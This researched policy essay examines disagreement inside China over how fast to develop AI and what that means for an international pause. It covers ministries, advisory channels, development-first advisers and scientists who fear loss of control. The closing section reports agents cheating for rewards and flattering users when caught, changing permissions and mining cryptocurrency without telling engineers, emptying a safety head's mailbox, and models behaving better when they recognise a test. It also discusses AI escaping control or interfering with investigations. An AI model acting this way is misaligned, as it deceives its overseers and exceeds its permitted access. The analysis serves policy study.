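# Disagreement within China over the speed of AI development, and what it means for an international pause

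## How China makes AI policy, and what a pause would ask of it

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and an international agreement to halt or slow development would need both of them. Inside China, officials, scientists and economists disagree about how fast AI should advance and which dangers deserve attention first. Some think the worst danger is falling behind. Others fear systems that escape human control, threats to Communist Party rule, or an investment boom that never pays off. Foreign commentary tends to treat them all as one actor, "Beijing". To tell them apart, readers need to know something about who makes the decisions, how advice reaches those people, and how little of either process outsiders can see.

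### Who decides

Xi Jinping heads both the Communist Party, as general secretary, and the state, as president. About 25 senior officials sit with Xi on the Party's Politburo, and a handful of them form its Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. The Politburo generally meets once a month to discuss policy proposals and progress on earlier targets, according to *High Politics in China* (2026), a review of the public record by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government under Premier Li Qiang. It issued the two main AI development plans, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of August 2025. The AI+ initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030.

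Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* finds that ministries and similarly ranked agencies have written almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. Five of these agencies recur in the debate over speed.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and algorithms. It has led on the binding AI rules and runs the system through which companies register and test their models before release. It is also a Party organ, because it serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

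The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state economic planner. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 showed how far China had fallen behind. The leadership then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though it never announced this role. The NDRC also leads the AI+ initiative and has a lot of influence over computing infrastructure.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, and its institutes set technical standards and run tests and certification. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans and funds research, and since a reorganisation in 2023 it has advised the top leadership through a Party commission on science. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, helps test AI for weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

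These agencies often make rules jointly. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT published a policy framework for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the country's first systematic treatment of the subject. Chinese ministries compete with each other, and the order in which they sign such a document is a clue to their standing. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. MIIT signed its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* first, followed by the CAC and then the NDRC.

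The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025, is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Sheehan traces it to 2024, when foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need its own institute to be considered for a new international network. The bureaucracy argued over who would own it and settled on an association of existing organisations, which Sheehan says sits under the NDRC. It is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members, though its name makes it look like the natural partner for foreigners worried about dangerous AI.

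In a September 2026 study, the legal scholars Xinhua Fu and Tao Huang compare Chinese AI governance to a "de facto federalism", according to the Hungarian news report *Nem úgy működik a kínai AI-gépezet, ahogy Washingtonból látszik* (Portfolio, 2026). The central government sets red lines on security, ethics, data and politics, while local governments compete to attract investment and build up the industry. A halt decided in Beijing would conflict with what many local officials are trying to achieve.

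### How a scientist's view reaches the leadership

The most visible route is the Politburo study session, where an invited expert lectures the top leaders and Xi then sets out a line. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, describes the process. A Politburo member or a senior policy body suggests a topic, and the general secretary presumably has the final say. The Party's Central Policy Research Office looks for a lecturer with help from the relevant ministry, and probably vets both the person and the text. Preparation takes months. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations who lectured in 2004, spent four months preparing a 45-minute talk, including several mock seminars. The expert usually speaks for about 80 minutes, followed by half an hour of questions and discussion and ten minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary. The Center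 for Strategic Translation notes that lecturers often finish with "work recommendations", so a scientist invited to lecture has a chance to ask the leaders for something.

It is unclear how much the leaders listen to the lectures. The official list, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, gives little help because it repeats for lecture after lecture that the members listened attentively and held a discussion. Scholars gave every lecture during the first term of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. In Xi's first term, 35 of the speakers were officials, executives and other non-scholars, and some sessions had no lecturer. Gore concludes that the sessions increasingly serve to signal policy. Of the four study sessions in 2025 that Takshashila Institution covers, an engineer lectured at one, the session on AI, a subject the Politburo had also studied in 2018.

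Anecdotes suggest that such lectures may influence policy. Zhang Li, an education researcher who lectured in 2006, believed that the talk led to higher subsidies for poor rural students. The subsidies rose afterwards, but the claim is Zhang's own, and the government may already have been planning the increase.

The State Council also holds its own sessions, and the director of a state-backed laboratory lectured at one on AI. Premier Li Qiang presided over this session on 11 February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). The lecturer was Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 黃 (2026), in *【ＡＩ】李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用*. His laboratory and its counterpart, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are central to the AI industries of their two cities. *What do Chinese scientists think about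 risks from AI?*, a Logogram newsletter essay on three leading researchers, describes Zhou's laboratory as among the most active Chinese groups in testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Zhou spoke directly to the cabinet, but the session's theme was the AI+ initiative, and most of Li's reported remarks concerned commercial use. No public account records what Zhou told the ministers about risk.

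Standing committees of experts work more slowly, and mostly on wording. MOST's committees published principles for AI ethics and governance in the years after 2017, and Sheehan finds traces of their language in later documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in 2023. Committees that write technical standards under the CAC may now have more influence. In 2025 one of them, TC260, and the national cybersecurity coordination centre published a framework of AI risks. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it, features prominently in it. TC260 is now writing standards based on the framework. The American research institute Carnegie Endowment (2023) also singles out Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and MIIT's research academy as bodies whose work feeds into rulemaking.

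Experts can also object in public while a rule is still in draft. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers of generative AI ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and the final text in July adopted many of them, according to a later Carnegie Endowment study. But technology companies were quietly lobbying for similar changes, and the leadership wanted growth, so the episode is weak evidence of what scholars could achieve if they pushed for tighter limits.

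Most advice is given in writing and kept secret. Scholars write internal reference reports, or *neican*, which reach decision-makers through direct channels rather than up through the hierarchy, as The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* explains. The Party's Central General Office collects submissions from provinces, the Xinhua news agency, think tanks and universities, and edits a selection into classified journals for senior leaders. An interested leader writes a comment, or *pishi*, on the report. It can approve a course of action and name the offices that must carry it out, according to China Media Project's *Written Comments*.

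According to Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?*, Chinese universities submitted 8,878 such reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, and Party committees adopted or commented on a little under half of those submitted over the period. These figures come from a database for the humanities and social sciences, so they don't show how many AI researchers submit reports.

Secrecy allows these reports to be more candid. Zhao (2022) interviewed officials and scholars who take part for *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, and found that the Party tolerates more criticism in the reports than in public. An author whose report displeases a leader risks little beyond never receiving a comment from that leader again. But the rewards favour topics that leaders already care about, which puts a scientist who wants to warn about a danger they have not yet recognised at a disadvantage. Some institutions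 pay up to 100,000 yuan, most of a typical academic's annual salary, for a report that draws a comment from a member of the Standing Committee.

### Anquan

Much of the confusion about Chinese views comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI specialists use the two terms for different problems. "Safety" usually means preventing a system from causing harm by accident or by acting against its makers' intentions. "Security" suggests protection against enemies such as hackers, spies and, in the Chinese case, people who challenge the Party.

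Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. Takshashila Institution's English summary of Xi's remarks at a February 2025 study session on public order lists "food and drug safety" alongside "network and AI security". "Food security" would have been wrong, because it means having enough to eat. But "AI safety" would have been as correct as "AI security", and many Western readers would then have thought Xi was talking about AI escaping human control.

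Xi has called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, but even specialists have changed how they translate *anquan* into English. When Xi used the phrase in 2018, translators at DigiChina, a Stanford University project, chose "secure", according to the project's *Forum*, a collection of expert comment. By 2025 the translation in circulation had "safe". A reader comparing the two English versions could conclude that Xi's concerns had shifted, although the Chinese phrase had not changed.

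Officials did change what they applied the word to. For years the CAC's main *anquan* concern in AI was "content security", which meant keeping chatbots and recommendation algorithms from spreading politically unwelcome material. Then in July 2024 the Central Committee, the Party's wider leadership body, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* in a passage on public security and public safety. Because of that placement, an expert interviewed by China Media Project took the call as the first reference at that level to AI safety in the sense of protecting the public. Context is a better guide to the meaning than the word itself. *Anquan* should be read as "security" in an MSS paragraph about foreign spies, but as "safety" in a TC260 standard on loss of control. Where there is too little context to tell, it is better to leave the word in Chinese.

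### What outsiders can and cannot see

Published official texts are the firmest evidence, because lower officials have to act on them, but they are heavily edited. Xinhua's reports of study sessions give the topic, the lecturer and selected remarks by Xi, and omit the discussion. A full speech may appear years later, as when Xi's November 2015 speech to the Politburo was published in August 2020. Experts can also draw different lessons from the same short text. Commenting for DigiChina on the official report of the 2025 study session on AI, Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck that it left out large language models and any prospect of human-level AI, while Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment stressed Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Both observations are correct, and which matters more depends on how much a reader infers from omissions.

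An essay signed by a minister shows what that minister wants on the record and that the content was permitted, but not that Xi agrees. In mid-September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to American talk of AI dangers by criticising "fearmongering". Within days, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported on an essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for quickly creating a system to control AI risks. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* treated the two statements as competing messages. They may be, but officials everywhere speak differently to foreign and domestic audiences, and Guo was answering foreigners while Chen was writing in a state-run magazine on internet policy.

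Scientists' remarks at conferences are harder to weigh. Prominent researchers avoid contradicting settled Party policy, and some repeat lines that officials have given them. They have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, which often include the more distant dangers of AI. Logogram argues that the warnings are unlikely to be a performance to lull foreigners, because most of the sources it cites are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to wholly Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. A more plausible reason to discount a warning is that the speaker wants to look far-sighted, especially if they came to the subject recently and do little work on it.

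Leaks are easy to overrate because they are rare and vivid. A leaked transcript from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, was determined to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would match or surpass human experts across fields. Liang may have exaggerated for investors, but the transcript is still good evidence of his own views, though weak evidence of what the government thinks.

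Outsiders do not see votes, if any take place, or the memos that ministries send one another. The Standing Committee rarely makes its agendas public. Leaders' written comments on reports are confidential, so even an author who receives one may not be able to find out what it led to. Analysts fill the gaps with interviews, and the careful ones say so; Sheehan labels parts of the map of the bureaucracy as informed speculation. Public silence from an official or a ministry is therefore poor evidence of agreement, and a claim that some adviser "persuaded Xi" nearly always rests on comparing texts from before and after the advice.

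### Pause, slowdown, cap

A pause is an agreed halt to training AI systems beyond some level of capability or computing power. The best-known proposal for one is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised in 2023. Its signatories asked developers to stop work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. They included Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

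A slowdown is an agreed reduction in the pace of frontier development, without a halt. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September 2026 the heads of three American companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, called for moderating frontier development, and that Chinese state media rejected the idea as a scheme to preserve American dominance.

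A capability cap limits how capable an AI system developers may build, with no restrictions below that limit. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on developing systems stronger than GPT-4. Its proposal would have been a cap if it had called for governments to ban such systems until researchers could show they were safe.

One place to set such a ceiling is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. A model would design a successor, write the training code, run the experiments and judge the results, and the successor would then do the same. *How China Thinks About AI*, a set of interviews by the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), reports that Chinese researchers have begun to publish on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement in this way.

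A pause would require China to use existing institutions for a new purpose. The CAC's mandatory tests take place before a model's release and grew out of concerns about content. A pause would apply earlier, during training, so some agency would have to know who was training which models, and on how many chips. The NDRC's work on computing infrastructure might be a starting point. Foreign governments would also want proof of compliance, and China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated. But factories and hospitals could keep adopting existing models during a halt to frontier development, and the AI+ targets measure adoption. A pause might therefore disrupt Beijing's stated economic plans less than the word suggests, at least at first.

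Whether Beijing would accept that cost matters well beyond China, because of an argument that Thompson often hears in conversations about AI safety. It runs in four steps:

1. The United States must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore the United States cannot slow down.

Thompson remarks that many well-informed people in the industry defend American strategy on these grounds just after saying they are no experts on China. The second step is open to dispute. Sheehan expects that, for now, what each government does at home will matter more than any exchange of promises. The third step, the claim about China at issue here, could mean that Xi would refuse a slowdown on any terms, only on the terms American companies have offered, or only while Chinese laboratories trail American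 ones. The argument permanently rules out a joint slowdown only if Xi would refuse one on any terms.

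## The case for putting development first

The claim that China will not slow down gained support on 2 December 2026, when two senior advisers on AI policy rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development at a conference in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese research institute on AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of development. Both are development-first advocates, the officials and advisers who believe that possible dangers are no reason to slow AI progress.

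### The Hong Kong forum

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the event, the 2026 International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Its theme was a trustworthy, *anquan* and inclusive future rather than faster AI, and Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, said in an opening speech that AI had moved from "what can it do" to "what should it do" (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, Xinhua). Gao and Gong spoke on a panel two days after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published new essays on the dangers of moving too fast.

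According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Gao also said that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" and that regulators should work on making systems trustworthy. But Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives. Gao also thought that cooperation between countries would make AI develop faster, which was part of the appeal of working with the United States.

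The panel is good evidence of what well-placed advisers believe and feel free to say in front of foreigners, but it should not be treated as an official reply. The South China Morning Post reported the remarks on 3 December, and other outlets' accounts draw on its report. Chinese state media covered the forum without mentioning them. Neither 谢 nor Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), a reprint from the overseas edition of People's Daily, mentions a slowdown or names Gao or Gong. If Beijing had planned the remarks as a message to Washington, its own news agencies would probably have carried them. Free Press Journal's headline calls the speakers "Chinese Leaders", but they are advisers.

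### Falling behind as the greatest danger

Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, interviewed Gong five weeks before the forum. Its headline sums up the argument: failing to develop is the greatest *bu anquan*. *Bu* means "not", so the phrase could mean that a country without advanced AI is insecure because it is exposed to rivals with better AI, or unsafe because it goes without the medical advances and accident prevention that AI could bring.

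In the interview, Gong said that AI is social as well as technical, and that nobody should insist on absolute safety before moving forward. Gong preferred "agile governance", in which officials adjust the rules as the technology changes, and wanted engineers to build ethical principles into their designs.

The idea is older than the current dispute. The Economist reported in August 2024 that Yin Hejun, the science minister, had used an old Party slogan to press for faster progress, writing that development, including in AI, was China's greatest source of security. It also reported that Zhu Songchun, director of a state-backed programme to build AGI, had said that goal was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. China was poor when it began that effort, but its leaders thought countries with the bomb could coerce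 those without it. Zhu's comparison suggests that AGI could create the same kind of divide.

Zhu did not want China to copy American companies, though. In March 2025 Zhu warned of "chaotic investment" in AI and called for breakthroughs in theory and philosophy instead of following Western paths, according to *‘Giving machines a heart’* (Cai, 2025). Putting development first therefore doesn't commit anyone to building ever larger language models. Someone with Zhu's views could want AGI urgently and still think much of the present spending is wasted.

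*China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, a Chinese essay translated by Sinification, suggests why being second in AI would be worse than being second in, say, high-speed rail. It describes AI as the "operating system" of future society, a technology that may reorganise production and shift power between those who have it and those who don't. If that is right, a country that falls behind will depend on foreign systems for much of its economy. Chinese companies have already seen the harm such dependence can do, because the United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China.

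The danger of falling behind is a good reason for China to refuse to slow down alone, but a weaker one if its rivals slow down by the same amount, because the gap would then stay roughly the same. A development-first advocate could answer that the gap itself is the problem, and that a country in second place has no reason to help preserve it.

### Growth with fewer workers

The economic argument starts with demography. China's population has fallen every year since 2022, and a shrinking workforce has to support a growing number of retired people. Living standards can keep rising only if each worker produces more, and AI is the most promising way to achieve that. The economy also needs a boost from AI in the near term. Weak household spending and a debt crisis in the property sector have weighed on it since the pandemic, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid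 'losing control'*.

Support for this view extends to China's top leaders. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called AI a new engine of world economic growth and urged countries to seize a rare historic opportunity, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. That was the first of his four points, and the second was that AI must always remain under human control. Premier Li Qiang raised both themes at the 2026 "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian, crediting AI with greater "innovation efficiency" and then warning of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology". Development-first advocates and people who worry about loss of control can therefore both fairly cite the two leaders.

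Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, set out a more detailed version in March 2026 at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials, economists and executives in Beijing. According to the China Development Research Foundation's newsletter, Li listed four goals for AI. Speed, meaning innovation and growth, came first, followed by wider social benefit, low environmental cost, and safety and control. Li's first recommendation was to turn efficiency gains inside individual companies into growth for the whole economy, which economists track through total factor productivity, the output from a given quantity of labour and capital. Li evidently did not expect the gains to spread by themselves. The argument from ageing depends on that spread, because faster office work does little to support pensions unless the time saved is put to good use.

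On the day of Xi's speech, People's Daily published examples of AI in use. One system imitates the diagnostic reasoning of experienced doctors of traditional Chinese medicine and serves more than 60 leading provincial hospitals and over a thousand local clinics. On ranches in Inner Mongolia, cameras recognise individual cattle by their faces so that machines can feed each animal the right amount. The newspaper credits this with a 25% improvement in feed use and a 20% fall in disease, but doesn't say who measured either figure. Even if these figures are too high, farms and clinics are getting these benefits from models that already exist.

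### What the AI+ targets measure

The State Council built the AI+ initiative around uses like these. The plan covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It calls for the use of "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not specify whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices, so officials have some room to decide whether the targets have been met.

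Because the targets measure how widely AI is used, China could still meet them during a halt to frontier training. If a Chinese laboratory built the most capable model in the world but let only a few hundred researchers use it, the adoption rate would barely change. The plan calls for better underlying models as one of several supporting measures, but it sets no numerical target for their capability and no date by which China should lead.

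This focus matches a common Chinese view of where the country's strengths lie. The essay that Sinification translated sums up this view in its title with the phrase "From 1 to 10, Not 0 to 1", which refers to scaling up an invention that already exists. Chi Zhang, a general manager at Alibaba's cloud business, told a 2026 summit in Shenzhen that China's greatest advantages were in applications because it has many entrepreneurs and engineers (South China Morning Post, 2026).

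The economic argument, at least as the government has turned it into targets, gives Beijing much more reason to resist limits on using AI than limits on training the most capable systems. Use and capability are still connected, since customers bring in money that can pay for training. Foreigners often read the targets as a plan to win a race to superhuman AI. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, and that many of the strengths they worry about are not critical to progress at the frontier. The 90% target for 2030 is weak evidence that China is about to overtake the United States, because it is only an ambition, and one about use rather than capability.

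A stronger economic argument against a slowdown is that modest tools on farms and in clinics may not make up for tens of millions of missing workers. Perhaps only systems that can do whole jobs unaided would, and these may require further advances at the frontier. The AI+ targets do not separate the benefits of modest tools from those of more capable systems, so they do not show how much growth China would lose by stopping at today's models.

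### What the laboratories say they want

Some Chinese companies want more than AI adoption. Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to investors in May 2026 showed that he is set on building AGI, and any limit on frontier training would directly restrict his company, DeepSeek. A plan that still let factories install chatbots would do little to address his concerns.

In January 2026 senior figures from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and the maker of the Kimi models discussed the next steps for large models. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports that competition had shifted from chatbots to agents, and from leaderboard scores to complex tasks in real settings. It also describes a turn towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers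 more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell whether an answer is right.

Automatic checking means that people no longer have to grade each answer during training. This falls well short of recursive self-improvement, because people still choose the problems, design the model and decide when to train the next one. But a company would also need good programming agents to automate its own research, so a laboratory can move towards self-improving AI while developing an ordinary commercial product, without announcing that goal or even having it.

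The same executives put China's chance of overtaking the United States at no more than 20%. Zhang was more optimistic at the Shenzhen summit, describing China as only "100 days behind" in frontier models. Amodei estimates the gap at six to twelve months, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. All of these people have a commercial interest in how large the gap looks, and they may not be measuring the same thing. On any of these estimates, the leading Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier that a limit on training would soon affect their plans.

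### Who should set the speed

Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the pace of AI should not depend on powerful figures with vested interests, a fairly clear reference to American executives. In September, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) had accused those executives of calling for a slowdown to keep their dominance of the market. As evidence, the Party-run newspaper pointed out that their companies were still buying computing power, releasing models, preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to influence the rules.

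Amodei, one of the executives, had supplied better evidence in the September essay that began the dispute. He advised democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", a passage that Qian quotes. Because the essay openly asks for a slowdown in which China stays behind, a Chinese official can object to it without assuming hidden motives.

The executives could still be right about the danger, because their motives have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. Those motives are a reason to check their claims and to reject terms that favour their companies. Gao has interests too, as the head of a laboratory that works on AI.

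Gong's alternative also has a gap. The market consists largely of the companies whose influence Gong objects to, and it gives them little reason to care about harm to people who are neither their customers nor their investors. Evidence is a better guide, but the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. The mandatory incident reports Gong calls for would help by obliging companies to disclose failures they might otherwise keep quiet.

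### AI as an aircraft

Gong's most developed idea is that governments should treat AI like civil aviation. Gong argued that AI is a system engineers build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Engineers can test what they have built, find out why it failed and repair it. Aviation is a good example of how strict rules can coexist with rapid innovation, because flying became far safer over the same decades in which it became cheap and common.

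Before a new type of airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must show through calculations, ground tests and test flights that it is safe within stated limits of speed, weight and altitude. The regulator then certifies the design. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and crews must report serious incidents, including near misses. Investigators look for the cause, and regulators can order every operator of that type of aircraft to make the same repair.

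Incident reporting is the easiest part to copy. Gong urged China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents companies must report, and to use the notification mechanism that the two governments announced after Xi's September summit with Donald Trump. The definition will matter a great deal, because governments would surely count an agent that deletes a hospital's records but might not count a model that tries and fails to evade its monitors during a test. For anyone worried about loss of control, a report of that near miss would be more valuable.

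Gong's summary of the comparison leaves out that aviation regulators also ground aircraft. In 1954 two Comets, the world's first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, and Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. In 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash, ahead of the American regulator. Aviation has been able to innovate partly because passengers trust that regulators will ground unsafe aircraft.

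The Comet's history also supports the fear of falling behind. A redesigned version did not enter service until 1958, when Boeing was about to take the market. Britain lost its lead in jet airliners even though halting was the right decision.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

The two sides are closer than they appear in headlines, because Gao's exception covers the kind of system that people who want a slowdown fear, one that exceeds its design limits or rewrites its own goals. Li Meng, another development-first advocate, listed speed as the first goal but also said that people must resolutely prevent AI from gaining the ability to escape human control. The danger is near, since the Hong Kong panel agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

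It is hard to tell which systems the exception covers. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who moderated the panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Gao's approach depends on someone identifying the dangerous systems so that work on the rest can continue. If nobody can do that until a system has crossed its limits, the restriction will come too late to prevent it.

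Even the wording is hard to apply. Developers of large models do not specify each ability beforehand, and new versions often do things that nobody planned. A broad reading of "exceeding design limits" could therefore cover almost every frontier model, while a narrow one might cover none until something went badly wrong. It is also hard to say what counts as rewriting goals. If a model selects the training data for its successor, and the successor ends up with different aims, neither model has changed its *own* goals, but the aims of the system in use have changed without anyone deciding that they should.

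An advocate of Gong's view could use the history of aviation to answer part of Xue's objection. The Comet's designers did not know its limits either, and the industry learned from the crashes to test for fatigue much more thoroughly. Engineers also leave a margin for what they don't know, typically building an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. The advocate could say that AI is at an early stage of the same process and that reports and investigations will make its limits clearer.

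But that process only works if investigators can still act after a failure. A plane crash kills a limited number of people, and regulators can ground the rest of the fleet for inspection. An AI system that had escaped human control might copy itself or interfere with the investigation. AI can also be dangerous earlier in development than an aircraft, which is harmless until it is built. A company may give a new model access to its computers and code long before public release, and certification at release would miss anything that went wrong before then.

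DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue would rather strengthen monitoring of model behavior than slow development, though Free Press Journal and Faisal do not mention this preference. Continuous monitoring would work better than a single test because it could detect when a model crossed a limit that nobody had predicted. It would have to cover training and internal use, and the people monitoring would need the authority and time to shut the system down.

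The aviation comparison still supports incident reports, independent investigation and strict testing, but it does not support the case against slowing down. A manufacturer has to establish an aircraft's limits and prove that it is safe before it can carry passengers. Gao would reverse this burden, leaving developers free to proceed unless a system falls into the dangerous class. If Xue is right about how little developers know in advance, applying aviation's rule to frontier models would mean holding back the most capable ones until the tests improve, which is close to what the American executives were asking for.

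## The case made by scientists who fear losing control of AI

Xue Lan's doubt that companies will know when a model crosses its limits is a mild version of a warning that some of China's most eminent scientists have given for years. These frontier-risk scientists argue publicly that people could lose control of AI, and some say this could lead to human extinction. The best known are Xue, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi. They differ considerably in the strength of their claims and the remedies they want. Zeng is the only one of the four known to have signed a call for a pause.

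### How far each of them goes

Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and heads the College of AI at Tsinghua University. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, adding that there was no question about it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech.

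According to China News Weekly, Yao said at the same conference two years later that the key question was how people and AI could form better teams, and that even Tsinghua and MIT might fall behind if their staff and students adapted too slowly. The magazine reported no warning about losing control, but the session was about AI in science, so this doesn't prove that he had changed his mind. Only nine months earlier, he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

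Zeng makes the strongest claims and has changed them least. He is a professor at Renmin University and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He said almost the same thing at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, and explained that the near-term danger exists because nobody has yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. The news site Guancha also quoted him as saying that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI, and that people should therefore never let AI make their decisions.

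That conclusion does not follow from its premise alone. Engineers cannot prove mathematically that an airliner is safe either, but people board it because tests and experience have made the remaining risk small. Zeng also has to show that the remaining risk from AI is too large, or too hard to measure, for the same approach to work.

Zhang was president of Baidu, the search company, before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He has made his case mostly through joint statements, including one in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war. That October, he, Yao and two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that the participants feared "unacceptable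 risks to humanity" from uncontrolled frontier development. In June 2026, however, the financial site CNFOL ran an interview with Zhang under a headline about seizing the boom in AI agents. He clearly does not want all AI development to stop, but this is compatible with his warnings, since an agent that books flights is far less capable than a superintelligence.

Xue approaches the problem through public policy. He is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. In May 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* which warned that advanced systems might bring an irreversible loss of human control. Xue also led the drafting of a Chinese paper that year on AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave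 the work to others. The doubts he expressed at the Hong Kong forum in December 2026 are the most modest of the four claims and the hardest for a development-first advocate to reject, because they don't depend on a forecast about superintelligence.

### From deception to extinction

The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with deception. In June 2025 Yao warned that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, so it had reason to collect the most alarming quotations, but the prediction is plausible. Developers train models by rewarding answers and actions that a grader approves. A model can earn the reward by doing the task well or by making the grader believe that it did, and a more capable model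 has more ways to mislead the grader.

By July 2026, Chinese scientists were discussing deception by AI as something they could already observe. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao reported on a session at that year's World AI Conference where Chinese and foreign experts described agents that cheat to get rewards and, when caught, tell the user he is quite right and apologise. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported that, since the start of the year, agents had also changed system permissions in the middle of the night, used a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency without telling its engineers, and emptied the mailbox of a head of safety.

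None of these agents threatened anyone's life, but deception undermines testing. A regulator who certifies an aircraft can assume that it doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, a good result is weak evidence of how the model will act afterwards. Both Gong Ke's certification and Xue's monitoring would then become less reliable just as the systems become more dangerous.

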